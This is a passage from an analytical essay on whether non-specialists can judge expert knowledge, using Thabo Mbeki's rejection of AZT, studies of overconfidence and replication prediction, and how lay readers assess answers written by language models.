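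Somebody also has to decide who the relevant experts are. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* warns against assuming that people know this. The choice can settle the answer in advance, since a judge who counts only people who believe HIV causes AIDS as AIDS experts will find that AIDS experts believe it. The boundaries of a field also depend on its history. If researchers in the 1980s had concluded that drug use caused AIDS, different people would have become the experts on it.

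Weinel would reply that outsiders should look at whom people work with and what research they have done, which an outsider can check without knowing who is right. Brink is easy to classify this way, but Duesberg is harder. A judge who is unsure whom to count as a specialist could try several definitions and see whether the result changes. For AZT it barely changes, because even if she counted every known dissident as a specialist, they would still be a tiny minority.

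A large majority of experts can be wrong, though. Goldman worries that a whole field might exaggerate its findings to win funding, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts are prone to much the same biases as novices, and that when the evidence is uncertain, their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than chance.

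Collins and Evans themselves write that science's defenders must give up "ownership of the universal and eternal" (quoted in Jackson, *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans*). But if Mizrahi's finding held for every kind of expert judgement, specialists' opinion would not even be the best guide available when a decision has to be made.

The specialists who recommended AZT, however, relied on randomised trials rather than unaided judgement, and such trials protect against many of the biases that worry Mizrahi. An outsider should therefore ask what the experts' agreement is based on as well as how many of them agree. To find out, she may have to open a paper, at least to check whether the researchers used a placebo group and how many babies in each group caught HIV.

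## Whether reading caused Mbeki's error

Weinel blames Mbeki's mistake about AZT on his reliance on reading. In his 2009 article, Weinel names three people, including Brink, who might have given Mbeki the literature, and says it "does not really matter" whether one of them did or Mbeki found it on the internet. Either way, Mbeki had learned about the drug from documents rather than from the scientists who worked on it.

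Other writers think it is important who chose the documents, or that Mbeki had reasons to welcome their conclusion before he read them. If these writers are right, his case is weaker evidence against reading scientific papers than Weinel supposes.

The government first refused to provide AZT before Brink's case against the drug reached Mbeki, so Mbeki's reading cannot explain that refusal. His reading might explain why he came to believe that AZT was too dangerous, and why the government kept refusing after the argument about cost had ended.

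### Brink's selection

In July 1999 Brink and Anita Allen, a science journalist, sent Mbeki dossiers of dissident material. Furman reports that Mbeki later told his biographer, Mark Gevisser, that this "sparked it off". Brink's manuscript summarised medical papers on the drug's toxicity.

Mbeki's office kept relying on Brink after the speech to parliament. In *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, Brink recalls that the president's office asked him for details when the manufacturer denied that anyone was suing over AZT. He supplied English and American cases from press reports, then learned that the English claimant had withdrawn and the Americans had not pursued their claims. A South African case in which he was acting had not reached the summons stage. Brink concedes that the company was technically correct.

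It is doubtful whether reading of this kind gave Mbeki primary source knowledge. He did read some journal articles, such as the 1985 paper he described to his advisory panel. But somebody who reads Brink's extract from a paper in *Nature Medicine* learns what Brink took from it. That is closer to popular understanding, the level below, and Brink was arguing for one side. A digest like his can also mislead more easily than a newspaper, because the journal names and page numbers make the reader feel that he has seen the originals.

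Reading an unselected set of scientific papers would probably have led Mbeki away from Brink's view, since Weinel's own search found no scientific paper from before the speech that clearly agreed with Brink.

Weinel could answer that only somebody who knows the field can tell that a digest is one-sided. Contact with specialists would have helped, but Mbeki could also have opened the papers the dissidents cited and read them to the end, as Cherry did with one of Papadopulos-Eleopulos's references.

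The testimonials Brink quotes suggest that his digest could persuade people who had none of Mbeki's political reasons to believe it. Paul Foot, an English investigative journalist, told Brink it had "convinced me completely". But Brink chose which praise to quote, and another journalist he mentions thought a crackpot had written the manuscript.

### Brink's reply to Weinel

Brink wrote his reply in 2009, after more than a decade of argument about AZT, and it is a good example of how a determined reader defends a wrong conclusion. He dismisses Weinel's worry about credibility on the grounds that the papers he cites appeared in reputable peer-reviewed journals and that nobody has suggested they are untrustworthy. He adds that the experts Mbeki should have asked had not read them.

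Brink has some evidence for this. In November 1999 a senior researcher at the Medical Research Council told a newspaper that the past year had produced no new evidence of AZT's adverse effects. Brink points to an article in *The Lancet* that September reporting that drugs of AZT's class were much more toxic than its authors had thought. He also quotes a South African HIV specialist calling AZT "harmless". If she meant it without qualification, she was wrong, and a reader who had just seen a list of the drug's side effects could reasonably have trusted her less.

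However, Brink takes Weinel to claim that AZT is "incontestably safe" in pregnancy. Weinel had written that the benefits largely outweighed the risks, and much of Brink's evidence isn't relevant to that claim. The *Nature Medicine* paper describes side effects in patients under treatment. A virologist's 1989 remark is about giving the drug to people who feel well. A follow-up of the Concorde trial found more deaths among adults who had started AZT early, but the full dose in that trial was many times what a pregnant woman would take on a short course. Brink even cites the skull and crossbones on a 25-milligram laboratory bottle, but that label is meant for people who handle the chemical and doesn't show how often a few weeks of tablets harm a mother or her baby.

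Brink also misreads a study of more than 20,000 patients, published in *The Lancet* in 2006. Control of the virus after starting combination treatment had improved since 1996, but rates of AIDS and death in the first year had not fallen. He concludes that the drugs are pointless and may even cause AIDS. But everyone in the study was on treatment, so it could not show whether treated patients did better than untreated ones. A lay reader could notice this in the passage Brink quotes.

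Some of Brink's evidence does concern the right patients. He cites studies of children exposed to AZT in the womb, including reports of damage that appears only after several months, which the Bangkok trial could not have ruled out. But he doesn't say how many children in a thousand were affected, or compare that with the number the drug saved from HIV.

Brink avoids the comparison by claiming that AZT and nevirapine do not prevent transmission from mother to child. Placebo-controlled trials of AZT had shown this to be false before Mbeki spoke. Brink bases the claim, his most important, mainly on a 130,000-word monograph by Papadopulos-Eleopulos and her colleagues. No journal published the monograph, which Brink says was much too long for any of them, although he defended his other sources because they were peer-reviewed.

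Weinel would be right to say that Brink equates credibility with publication in a good journal. But the worst mistakes in the reply are in its reasoning, and a reader can find them without inside knowledge of AIDS research.

### Virodene and other reasons for distrust

Mbeki quarrelled with the drug regulator over Virodene two years before he received Brink's manuscript. In January 1997 the Vissers told the health minister that their unofficial trial was going well, but that an "AIDS establishment" was blocking them to protect drug companies' profits. Nattrass writes that the minister invited them to address the cabinet with some of their patients. The ministers gave them a standing ovation, and Mbeki later wrote that it was a privilege to hear the patients' testimony.

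The regulator and the University of Pretoria's ethics committee both refused to approve a trial of Virodene. An independent review found that the Vissers had given the drug to people before completing laboratory or animal tests. Its main ingredient was an industrial solvent known to damage the liver. A team appointed by the health minister recommended abolishing the regulator, but the body that replaced it also turned the Vissers down.

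This affair probably prepared Mbeki to believe Brink. He had heard that profit was corrupting AIDS science, and he had seen officials stop what looked to him like a cheap South African cure. But the affair does not show that he had already rejected the science. As Nattrass points out, he was helping the Vissers to get the regulator's approval, which a new drug is supposed to have. He also supported conventional AIDS policy until 1998, and reprimanded senior officials if he saw them without their red AIDS ribbons.

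Camp (2015) argues in *Thabo Mbeki's AIDS Denialism* that immersion in dissident literature does not sufficiently explain Mbeki's error. Mbeki wanted an African Renaissance, in which the continent would solve its own problems and depend less on the West. The dissidents blamed African AIDS on poverty, which Mbeki could blame on a world economy that favoured rich countries. In Camp's view, Mbeki found the dissidents because he was looking for opinions that suited this programme.

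The motive is plausible, but the order of events doesn't fit very well. Brink and Allen sent Mbeki their dossiers after he had spent years supporting orthodox policy. In January 2000 he sent the dissident David Rasnick a list of questions with the health minister's answers, which were still entirely orthodox. Nattrass adds that Mbeki's economic policies were conventional, which is odd if he was using AIDS to fight the world economic order. Camp's account is better at explaining why the dissidents' ideas appealed to him than how he came across them.

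He also had good reason to distrust drug companies. About forty of them took his government to court over a law that would let it buy cheaper medicines, and the Clinton administration threatened trade sanctions. The Treatment Action Campaign distrusted the companies too, and joined that case on the government's side, but it still accepted the trials that showed AZT worked.

South Africans had reasons to be suspicious of medicine as well. Colonial authorities had used an outbreak of plague to justify removing Africans from their homes, and the apartheid state had tried to develop biological weapons for use against black leaders. Mbeki believed that the standard account of AIDS portrayed Africans as promiscuous carriers of germs. This helps explain why he resisted the idea of a sexually transmitted epidemic, but it has less to do with whether AZT causes anaemia. Not everyone who shared the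 suspicion reached his conclusion. In 1988 Jabulani Nxumalo, an intellectual in the African National Congress, called the theory that AIDS came from Africa racist and suggested that Western military laboratories might have made the virus, but he did not doubt its existence.

Gumede thinks Mbeki was sincere and that cost also influenced the government. The finance minister called talk of the drugs' effectiveness "a lot of voodoo". Nattrass objects that preventing infections in babies would have saved the health service money, because treating sick children cost more. The health minister also turned down free nevirapine. Mbeki's spokesman did complain that the state would have to bring up the orphans whom the drug saved. But Nattrass finds it hard to believe that the government invented a scientific doubt to save money by letting children die, and the finance minister later paid for a treatment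 programme. She concludes that we will probably never know how much each motive contributed.

### Whether it was reasonable to consult the dissidents

Furman asks whether Mbeki had a respectable scientific reason to look outside the mainstream. By the late 1990s most researchers explained AIDS by a single virus. Furman argues that the virus alone did not explain why the disease was so much more common in southern Africa than in Europe or the United States. Mbeki told his panel that sub-Saharan Africa had a tenth of the world's people and 85 per cent of the cases. Because the dissidents did address poverty, Furman concludes that consulting them was "not wholly unreasonable", though Mbeki was wrong to follow them in rejecting the viral explanation. Scientists had been rational to accept it, especially once drugs that attacked the virus proved effective.

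This defence fits the panel of 2000 better than the speech of 1999, which was about the toxicity of a drug. Even for the panel, Mbeki may have got the question from the dissidents. By Furman's own chronology, Mbeki began to stress poverty as a cause of AIDS shortly after Rasnick's reply had mentioned it. He could also have asked epidemiologists who accepted the role of HIV why poor people caught the virus more often.

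Furman still holds Mbeki responsible. Ignorance excuses a harmful decision only if the person took proper care in forming his beliefs, which includes noticing when people as well placed to judge disagree with him. Mbeki's party colleagues mostly kept quiet. Andrew Feinstein, then an MP for the party, said they feared a leader who could make or break their careers. Furman argues that Mbeki had suppressed their disagreement, and that a politician should be suspicious when colleagues he would expect to argue with him stay silent.

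If this is right, Mbeki's power made his reading more dangerous, because a private citizen who gets carried away by a dossier usually has friends who will tell him so.

### What happened when Mbeki heard from specialists

Hearing from specialists should have changed Mbeki's mind if he went wrong because he had no contact with them, but it should have made little difference if he went wrong because the dissidents' conclusions suited him.

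Mbeki heard from many experts. Early in 2000 Makgoba sent him detailed arguments against Papadopulos-Eleopulos's paper. In March a group that included the chairman of the coming Durban AIDS conference asked him to reconsider providing drugs to pregnant women, and he replied that there had once been a similar consensus about thalidomide. When his panel met again in July, it had grown from 37 members to 52, by Furman's count, and the new members were orthodox scientists. The panel heard evidence that antiretrovirals substantially reduced transmission.

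None of this persuaded him. At a private party meeting in September 2000, he questioned whether the virus existed. He later helped write a long anonymous attack on AIDS science, which reached members of parliament in 2002. The version he sent to Gevisser in 2007 was twice as long and cited material from as late as August 2006.

In September 2022 Mbeki said he would still raise the same questions, according to News24's *TAC slams Mbeki for repeating his 'HIV denialist' views, demands apology*. He argued that one virus could not cause all the illnesses in the syndrome, but that it did harm the immune system, and that the weakened immune system led to the illnesses. What he said about the immune system is close to what doctors say. But he also said that a positive HIV test did not necessarily mean a person had the virus. In a statement that appears in IT-Online's *Scientific bodies condemn AIDS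 denialism fuelled by Mbeki* (2022), the Academy of Science of South Africa made clear that it thought his explanation was no different from his old position.

This record counts against Weinel's suggestion that asking the experts would have corrected Mbeki. They told him what they thought, and he didn't believe them. Weinel could reply that a few letters and two meetings are not immersion, which takes years. That is true, but a president can't spend years among specialists on every drug he has to decide about. In 2009 Weinel made a much simpler criticism, that Mbeki didn't seek expert advice the way politicians usually do.

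The case of the health minister, Tshabalala-Msimang, also fits poorly with the view that contact was what mattered. She had degrees in health-related subjects and access to the regulator's reports, and she gave orthodox answers to Mbeki's questions for Rasnick, but she ended up calling antiretrovirals poison. Loyalty to the president seems a likelier explanation than a lack of contact with doctors.

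Even so, Mbeki's stubbornness after 1999 does not prove that motive caused his original error. Most of the specialists reached him after he had told parliament that AZT might be dangerous to health, when changing his mind would have meant backing down publicly. In the summer of 1999 he had much less to lose. Nobody can now know what he would have thought of Brink's manuscript if he had shown it to Makgoba first.

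## What experiments show about people with a little knowledge

We can't test what Mbeki would have concluded if he had read different documents in the summer of 1999, but psychologists can give ordinary people something to read and then measure both what they know and how much they think they know. How closely the two match is called calibration. Someone who is on average 80 per cent sure of her answers but gets only 60 per cent right is overconfident by 20 points.

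Reading a little probably does no harm if the reader's knowledge and confidence rise together. It is dangerous when only confidence rises, because a reader who already feels sure has less reason to ask anyone else.

### Beginners

Evidence for this danger comes from Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), which reports six studies. In four of them, people learned a task by trial and error, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. They found out after every case whether they had been right. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect clues, as Dunning explains in an article extracted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

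Participants began cautiously, but after only a few cases they were much more confident than accurate, because they had built ambitious and mistaken theories on very little experience. Later cases showed them their mistakes. Their confidence then levelled off while their performance slowly improved, and after that it began to rise again. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy. Young adults' ratings of their own financial literacy rose steeply, while actual knowledge grew slowly throughout adulthood. The laboratory samples may have been small, since Vice mentions forty participants, presumably in one of the studies.

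These beginners learned from practice and never had to read anything, so they only loosely resemble people with beer-mat knowledge. Someone who has memorised a slogan has no run of early successes to build a theory on, but she also gets no later cases that could prove her wrong.

In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) tested something closer to beer-mat knowledge. They asked 86 American undergraduates to diagnose six imaginary patients. Each patient's symptoms appeared in three stages, and at each stage the students chose one of four diseases and said how sure they were. One group had no help, another had five minutes with a sheet of diseases and their symptoms before starting, and a third kept the sheet throughout.

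The students who had only five minutes with the sheet did worst. They were 9 percentage points less accurate than the students with no sheet, and 16 points more overconfident. Since the researchers calculated overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, about 9 of those 16 points came from lower accuracy and about 7 from higher confidence. The students who kept the sheet were the least overconfident, but this doesn't show that more knowledge reduces overconfidence, because they could look things up whenever they wanted.

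The same students then diagnosed six new patients, this time with the option to stop after any stage. Those who had only briefly seen the sheet asked for a second set of symptoms in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent in each of the other groups. They were again the most overconfident, but their diagnoses were now about as accurate as everyone else's. Later symptoms had not clearly improved accuracy in the first experiment either, so skipping them made very little difference. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes' study can make people stop asking questions too soon, but it doesn't show that stopping early made their diagnoses less accurate.

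### Opponents of scientific consensus

*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) compared what people knew about science with what they thought they knew. Its five studies covered seven issues on which scientists largely agree, as well as Covid-19 vaccines, masks and social distancing. The people most opposed to the consensus knew the least but, PsyPost (2022) reports, ranked their own knowledge among the highest.

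Part of any such gap can arise without special arrogance. If people with little evidence of their own ability all assume they are roughly average, those who score worst will overrate themselves most. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths show in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* that such prior beliefs could produce the familiar pattern in which poor performers misjudge how well they did. A weaker ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could also produce it. But these prior beliefs alone would not explain Light's result, because opponents of the consensus rated their own knowledge higher than other people rated theirs.

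In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, however, people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists that genetically modified food is safe and that humans are warming the planet. This finding may be compatible with high confidence among the strongest opponents. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that people with strong attitudes were highly confident, whether or not their knowledge justified it. A survey with many strong supporters of science could therefore find that confident people agree with scientists, while a survey focused on the strongest opponents would find that they are confident too.

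None of this shows that a little reading turned anybody against the consensus. A person might reject a vaccine for political reasons and only afterwards come to feel well informed about it. The surveys also measured how much people knew, but not whether they had learned it from a slogan, a newspaper or a journal, so they are weak evidence about any particular kind of knowledge, such as beer-mat knowledge.

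### Easy articles and introductory texts

Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster studied popular science writing directly. Their 73 participants had to advise a friend who was wondering about a scientific claim. They read articles from both publications for experts and the mainstream press, such as the German tabloid *Bild*.

According to the British Psychological Society, participants found both kinds of article credible and were more inclined to believe the claim after reading either. But after a popular article they agreed with the claim more, felt surer that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer and her colleagues think that jargon and detail remind readers how complicated a subject is. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, they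 write that an easy account can leave readers with the impression of "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand".

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that the 2017 experiment's sample of 73 people is small. The criticism is fair, but that experiment is not the only evidence for the effect. Scharrer and colleagues (2021) also cite their 2012 study, which found that easy texts are more persuasive and lead non-experts to overestimate their ability to evaluate them.

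The 2017 experiment measured how much readers agreed with a claim, not whether they were right to agree. Losing interest in asking an expert does little harm if the article is accurate and the science is settled.

People in the experiment were also less sure of themselves after reading technical articles for professionals than after reading popular ones. If this held for research papers, moving from popular understanding to primary source knowledge would make readers humbler. But articles for professionals may be much easier than research papers, and the effect may wear off. Brink had been reading about AZT for more than a decade when he answered Weinel, and by then reading jargon evidently no longer made him think he should ask a specialist.

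Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, found much less cause for concern. They paid American online workers to read 1,141 words on natural selection, adapted from a biology textbook, or an equally long passage about comets. In one experiment with 452 people, the natural selection group scored 12 out of 24 on a test about natural selection, and the comet group scored 10. Confidence rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale in the natural selection group, compared with 1 point in the comet group.

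Two extra marks out of 24 is a gain of about 8 percentage points, so knowledge and confidence grew by similar amounts. People who had read about natural selection were still overconfident by about 17 points, but the comet readers were overconfident by about 14, and the difference could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the text could have added several points of overconfidence, but a large surge like the one in the zombie diagnoses is unlikely.

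Withall and colleagues also tried to make readers more cautious. In an earlier experiment with 229 people, some versions of the text ended with a warning that most non-experts do not have a good grasp of natural selection. Confidence rose by 12 points with the warning and 14 without it, not a clear difference. Taking the test before reading worked better, reducing overconfidence at the end from 19 points to 11. This was mainly because people who had already seen the questions learned more, and lower confidence contributed very little.

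Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, asked people about things their lessons had left out. Students who had taken an introductory finance class were more likely than students from another class to say they recognised finance terms the researchers had made up. The same thing happened after a class in psychology and law, and two years later the students still claimed to know more than they did.

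Students who choose finance may be more inclined to bluff, so Atir and Dunning also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a short course on GPS or on something else. Those who learned about GPS claimed to know more invented GPS terms than the others did. They were also surer of their knowledge of real material that the course had not covered, even after allowing for their test scores. Atir and Dunning explain that a basic outline of a subject helps people think of plausible meanings for words they have never met.

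A reader can therefore judge fairly well how much she learned from a text and still underestimate how much it left out. This mistake matters more when she has to choose between experts, because introductions often omit what specialists dispute. In INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, Dunning warns that people who think they have mastered a topic may be less likely to "defer to real experts". The prediction is reasonable, but the studies tested what people claimed to know, not whether they ignored an expert's advice.

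### Searching for more

Campaigns against misinformation often tell readers who doubt an article to look for other sources. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans. Participants rated recent news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

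In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged half of 3,006 people to search online before judging whether an article was true. This raised the chance of someone calling a false article true from about 30 per cent to about 36 per cent, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. In the next experiment, 1,010 people rated a false article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had been wrong changed their answer to false.

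The story's age and prominence made little difference. Searching still raised belief in false articles by 6.6 points among 982 people who saw them three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear. Among 386 people who read false articles about Covid-19, it raised belief by 6.7 points.

The fifth experiment, with 1,677 people, recorded participants' Google searches and the results, and found the largest effect, 10.7 points. People often searched in what researchers call a data void, a subject on which the search engine has little reliable material. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63 per cent returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Mbeki may have found virusmyth.net by a similar accident, if he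 searched for words that mainly dissidents used.

The rise in false belief occurred mainly among people whose search results included unreliable sites. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who search badly may also be easier to mislead. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by pasting in a headline or web address.

Searching also made people more likely to believe *true* articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. For every 100 true and 100 false articles, searching in the fifth experiment would have led people to believe about 15 more of the true ones and 11 more of the false ones. Whether searching left people better informed therefore depended on how much of what they checked was false. In the three experiments where people rated an article before and after searching, belief rose less for true articles than for false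 ones.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that searching had the opposite effect. When 104 people searched the internet after watching misleading videos about the pandemic, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, so many may have been looking for reasons to reject them. The topic cannot explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in false articles about Covid-19.

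In both studies, people spent minutes searching for information about news stories and videos, which is closer to popular understanding than to reading journals. The studies also show that reading more doesn't always mean learning more. A president who reads ten more pages may learn something from them or may only find the same information repeated on each page.

### Lay people and research papers

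Some of the best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from experiments in which people predict whether a published study will give the same result when researchers repeat it. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to make this prediction for 27 well-known findings. They were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

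About 52 per cent of the 27 findings had replicated, so somebody who always predicted success would have been right that often. The lay people did somewhat better, and did better still when given a short statement about the evidence. The statement gave the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the claimed effect with how well they fit no effect, and explained it in words.

But experts had written the plain descriptions that these participants read and had worked out how strong the evidence was. The participants also had everyday experience of the subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and her colleagues concluded that the most counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. A lay person has spent her life among other people and may notice when a claim about people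 sounds odd, but she has no such experience of how the body processes AZT.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, tested laypeople's predictions without experts' help. They gave 405 online workers material from 89 psychology papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate. More than half of the workers had at least a bachelor's degree. For each paper, they read the abstract and then a description of an experiment without its results, and estimated the chance that the findings would appear again. They typically spent about half an hour on two papers.

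The respondents clearly tried. About 92 per cent of their answers gave the correct number of people in the original experiment, and they tended to agree on which sentence stated the main finding. In two-thirds of the answers, they claimed to have at least a general idea of what the study had found.

The readers were still far too trusting. Only 36 of the 89 studies (40 per cent) had replicated, but the readers' average estimate was above 50 per cent for every paper, so in effect they predicted that all would replicate. They also could not tell the better papers from the worse ones, since they gave no higher estimates to the studies that replicated.

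They also trusted clear writing. When readers said a paper's main claim was very clear to them, they put its chance of replicating at 74 per cent on average, but only 32 per cent of those papers had replicated. When they said they had no idea what the study had found, they put the chance at 61 per cent, and 52 per cent had replicated. The link between clarity and failure to replicate was weak, and could be due to chance when Wang and colleagues compared whole papers, so clarity was a poor guide to replication but not a reliable warning sign. Readers' trust in clear writing resembles what Scharrer found with newspaper articles. They seem to treat the ease of following a claim as a reason to believe it.

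The task was hard partly because Wang and colleagues had cut out the results, and in Hoogeveen's experiment information about the strength of the results helped most. The papers were also difficult to judge. Professional researchers who made predictions for the same replication project were right 58 per cent of the time, while predicting failure for all 89 papers would have been right 60 per cent of the time. If specialists do no better than that, we can infer little from the lay readers' failure about what immersion would have added.

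The experiment is therefore the closest available test of primary source knowledge, though still a loose one. Collins imagines a reader with whole papers, a library and plenty of time, whereas Wang's readers had extracts and no chance to see how other scientists had responded. Cherry found the weaknesses in the review that Mbeki admired by looking at such responses.

### The results by rung

The table assigns each study to the closest level of knowledge. "Not measured" in the last column means the study neither compared people's confidence with their accuracy nor tested whether reading had made them more confident.

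| Closest rung | Study | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Sanchez and Dunning | Improved slowly with practice | Rose much faster than accuracy, then levelled off for a while |
| Beer-mat knowledge | Hong and colleagues | Fell by 9 points in one experiment, no clear change in the other | Overconfidence rose, and students asked for less information |
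| Beer-mat knowledge, loosely | Light and colleagues | Strongest opponents of consensus knew least | They thought they knew most |
| Popular understanding | Scharrer and colleagues, 2017 | Not measured | Higher after popular articles than after expert ones |
| Popular understanding | Withall and colleagues | Rose by 2 marks in 24 | Rose roughly in line with knowledge |
| Popular understanding | Atir and Dunning | More false claims to recognise invented terms | Rose even for material the course had not covered |
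| Popular understanding, by searching | Aslett and colleagues | More belief in false news, and often in true news | Not measured |
| Popular understanding, by searching | *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* | Less belief in misleading videos | Not measured |
| Between popular understanding and primary source knowledge | Hoogeveen and colleagues | 59 per cent correct, or 67 with the strength of the evidence | Not measured |
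| Primary source knowledge | Wang and colleagues | 40 per cent correct, with no sign that readers could tell good papers from bad | Not measured, but estimates were too high and rose with clarity |

The rows don't show what happens to one person as she learns more, because each study used different people, subjects and measures. Only Scharrer's experiment compared popular articles with more technical ones, and it did not test accuracy. Wang's readers did worse than Hoogeveen's, but they had a harder set of studies and less help.

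Nobody in the experiments in the table had to choose between two experts or say which papers specialists take seriously. Predicting replications comes closest, since specialists should learn to doubt a finding that fails to replicate. But specialists can ignore a paper that nobody has tried to replicate, as physicists did with Weber's, and a reader who is bad at predicting replications could still be good at noticing that nobody cites a paper.

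No experiment appears to have followed people while they read about one scientific question for months, either. The university classes that Atir and Dunning studied lasted longer than the laboratory sessions, but students in a class have a teacher and exams. Mbeki, Brink and the AIDS activists all read for much longer than half an hour, which could have reduced overconfidence or increased it. In the zombie diagnoses, beginners' confidence stopped rising only when later cases proved their theories wrong. A person who reads alone for a year will learn many more facts than those beginners did, but she may never find one that forces her to admit a mistake.

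## How well non-specialists judge technical text written by AI

Everything Mbeki read about AZT had a human author, so he could at least have asked who that author was. A patient who wants to know about a drug today can ask a large language model, a program that has processed an enormous amount of text and can generate more like it. She gets several well-organised paragraphs in a few seconds, often with references. They may be correct, but some of the signs that once helped her judge a writer are much less useful for judging these paragraphs.

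### What technical writing used to reveal

People who used a field's terms correctly, set out their arguments in the standard order and cited the literature had usually trained in that field, because those habits take years to learn. Ginsparg gave this explanation for his style filter at arXiv. These signs helped readers tell trained writers from untrained ones, but they did not show that a claim was true.

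A language model can write like a specialist without having had a specialist's training. Its correct use of technical terms can therefore be weak evidence that an answer is true, as Goldman's way of weighing evidence shows. Suppose 90 per cent of physicists and 10 per cent of amateurs use the terms of physics correctly. Correct terms then multiply the odds that a writer is a physicist by nine. If a model uses them correctly in 95 per cent of its true answers and 90 per cent of its false ones, they multiply the odds that an answer is true by only 1.06. A reader who was 50 per cent confident in the answer should then become about 51 per cent confident.

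The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and that clinicians who checked the AI answers generally found no major harmful errors. However, readers have difficulty spotting the occasional wrong answer because it looks like the others.

A non-specialist also can't investigate who wrote an AI answer as she could with Brink, whom anyone could find out was a lawyer. She can learn only the name of a company. The company has commercial interests and a reputation, and published tests of its model are a kind of track record. But if a model scores 90 per cent on a medical examination, a patient still can't tell from that score whether its answer to her own question is right. Inventing a reference could also end a doctor's career, a risk that a model doesn't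 face.

### What a reader on each rung can still catch

A reader with only beer-mat knowledge can notice when a text contradicts the one fact she knows or recommends something plainly wrong. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes how a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification that contained planted errors. All three objected to some part of an ethically dubious scheme for monitoring people. Only the programmer noticed a weakness that would let an attacker tamper with the database, and even the programmer only partly noticed a contradiction about whether the system should process data immediately or in batches. Three people are very little evidence, but the example suggests that recognising even a contradiction can take technical knowledge.

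Popular understanding should help non-specialists spot bad advice that conflicts with what newspapers and doctors tell everyone, such as advice to sleep off severe chest pain. It should help them much less in spotting a wrong dose or an interaction between two drugs, because popular accounts seldom go into such detail.

A reader who can use the research literature has a better check, because she can look up the references and see whether each paper exists and supports the sentence that cites it. She needs a library and some patience, but she doesn't need to know any specialists. Cherry used this method to find that Papadopulos-Eleopulos had cited an article in support of a claim that contradicted the article's own conclusion. She can't learn from this check which important papers the model left out, or which of the cited papers specialists ignore.

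Most people probably don't check the citations in AI-written answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which answers people preferred from models that could search the web. Citations that supported the claim made an answer more popular, with a statistical weight of 0.29, but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. People seem to have rewarded the presence of references without reading them. For scientific questions, however, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges preferred fewer citations overall but more varied ones. This preference for variety doesn't show that the judges opened the references.

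Specialists can be just as lax about checking citations. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, and one caught an answer that treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. But when the system gave full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them, and the others found wrong citations by accident.

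### Lay readers and AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well lay people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions came from school and professional examinations, and others were trivia.

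Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. A participant who was guessing would rate the right one higher half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The probabilities that the models calculated for each possible answer, which users don't normally see, did much better on the same measure, ranking the right answer higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

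Long explanations made participants more confident than short ones did, but no better at spotting mistakes. On the examination questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, it was right 33 per cent of the time, and the model's was right 39 per cent of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin some explanations with a phrase meaning "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants' confidence followed these phrases closely. When the phrase matched the model's hidden probability for its answer, people became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, though their own answers to the examination questions did not improve.

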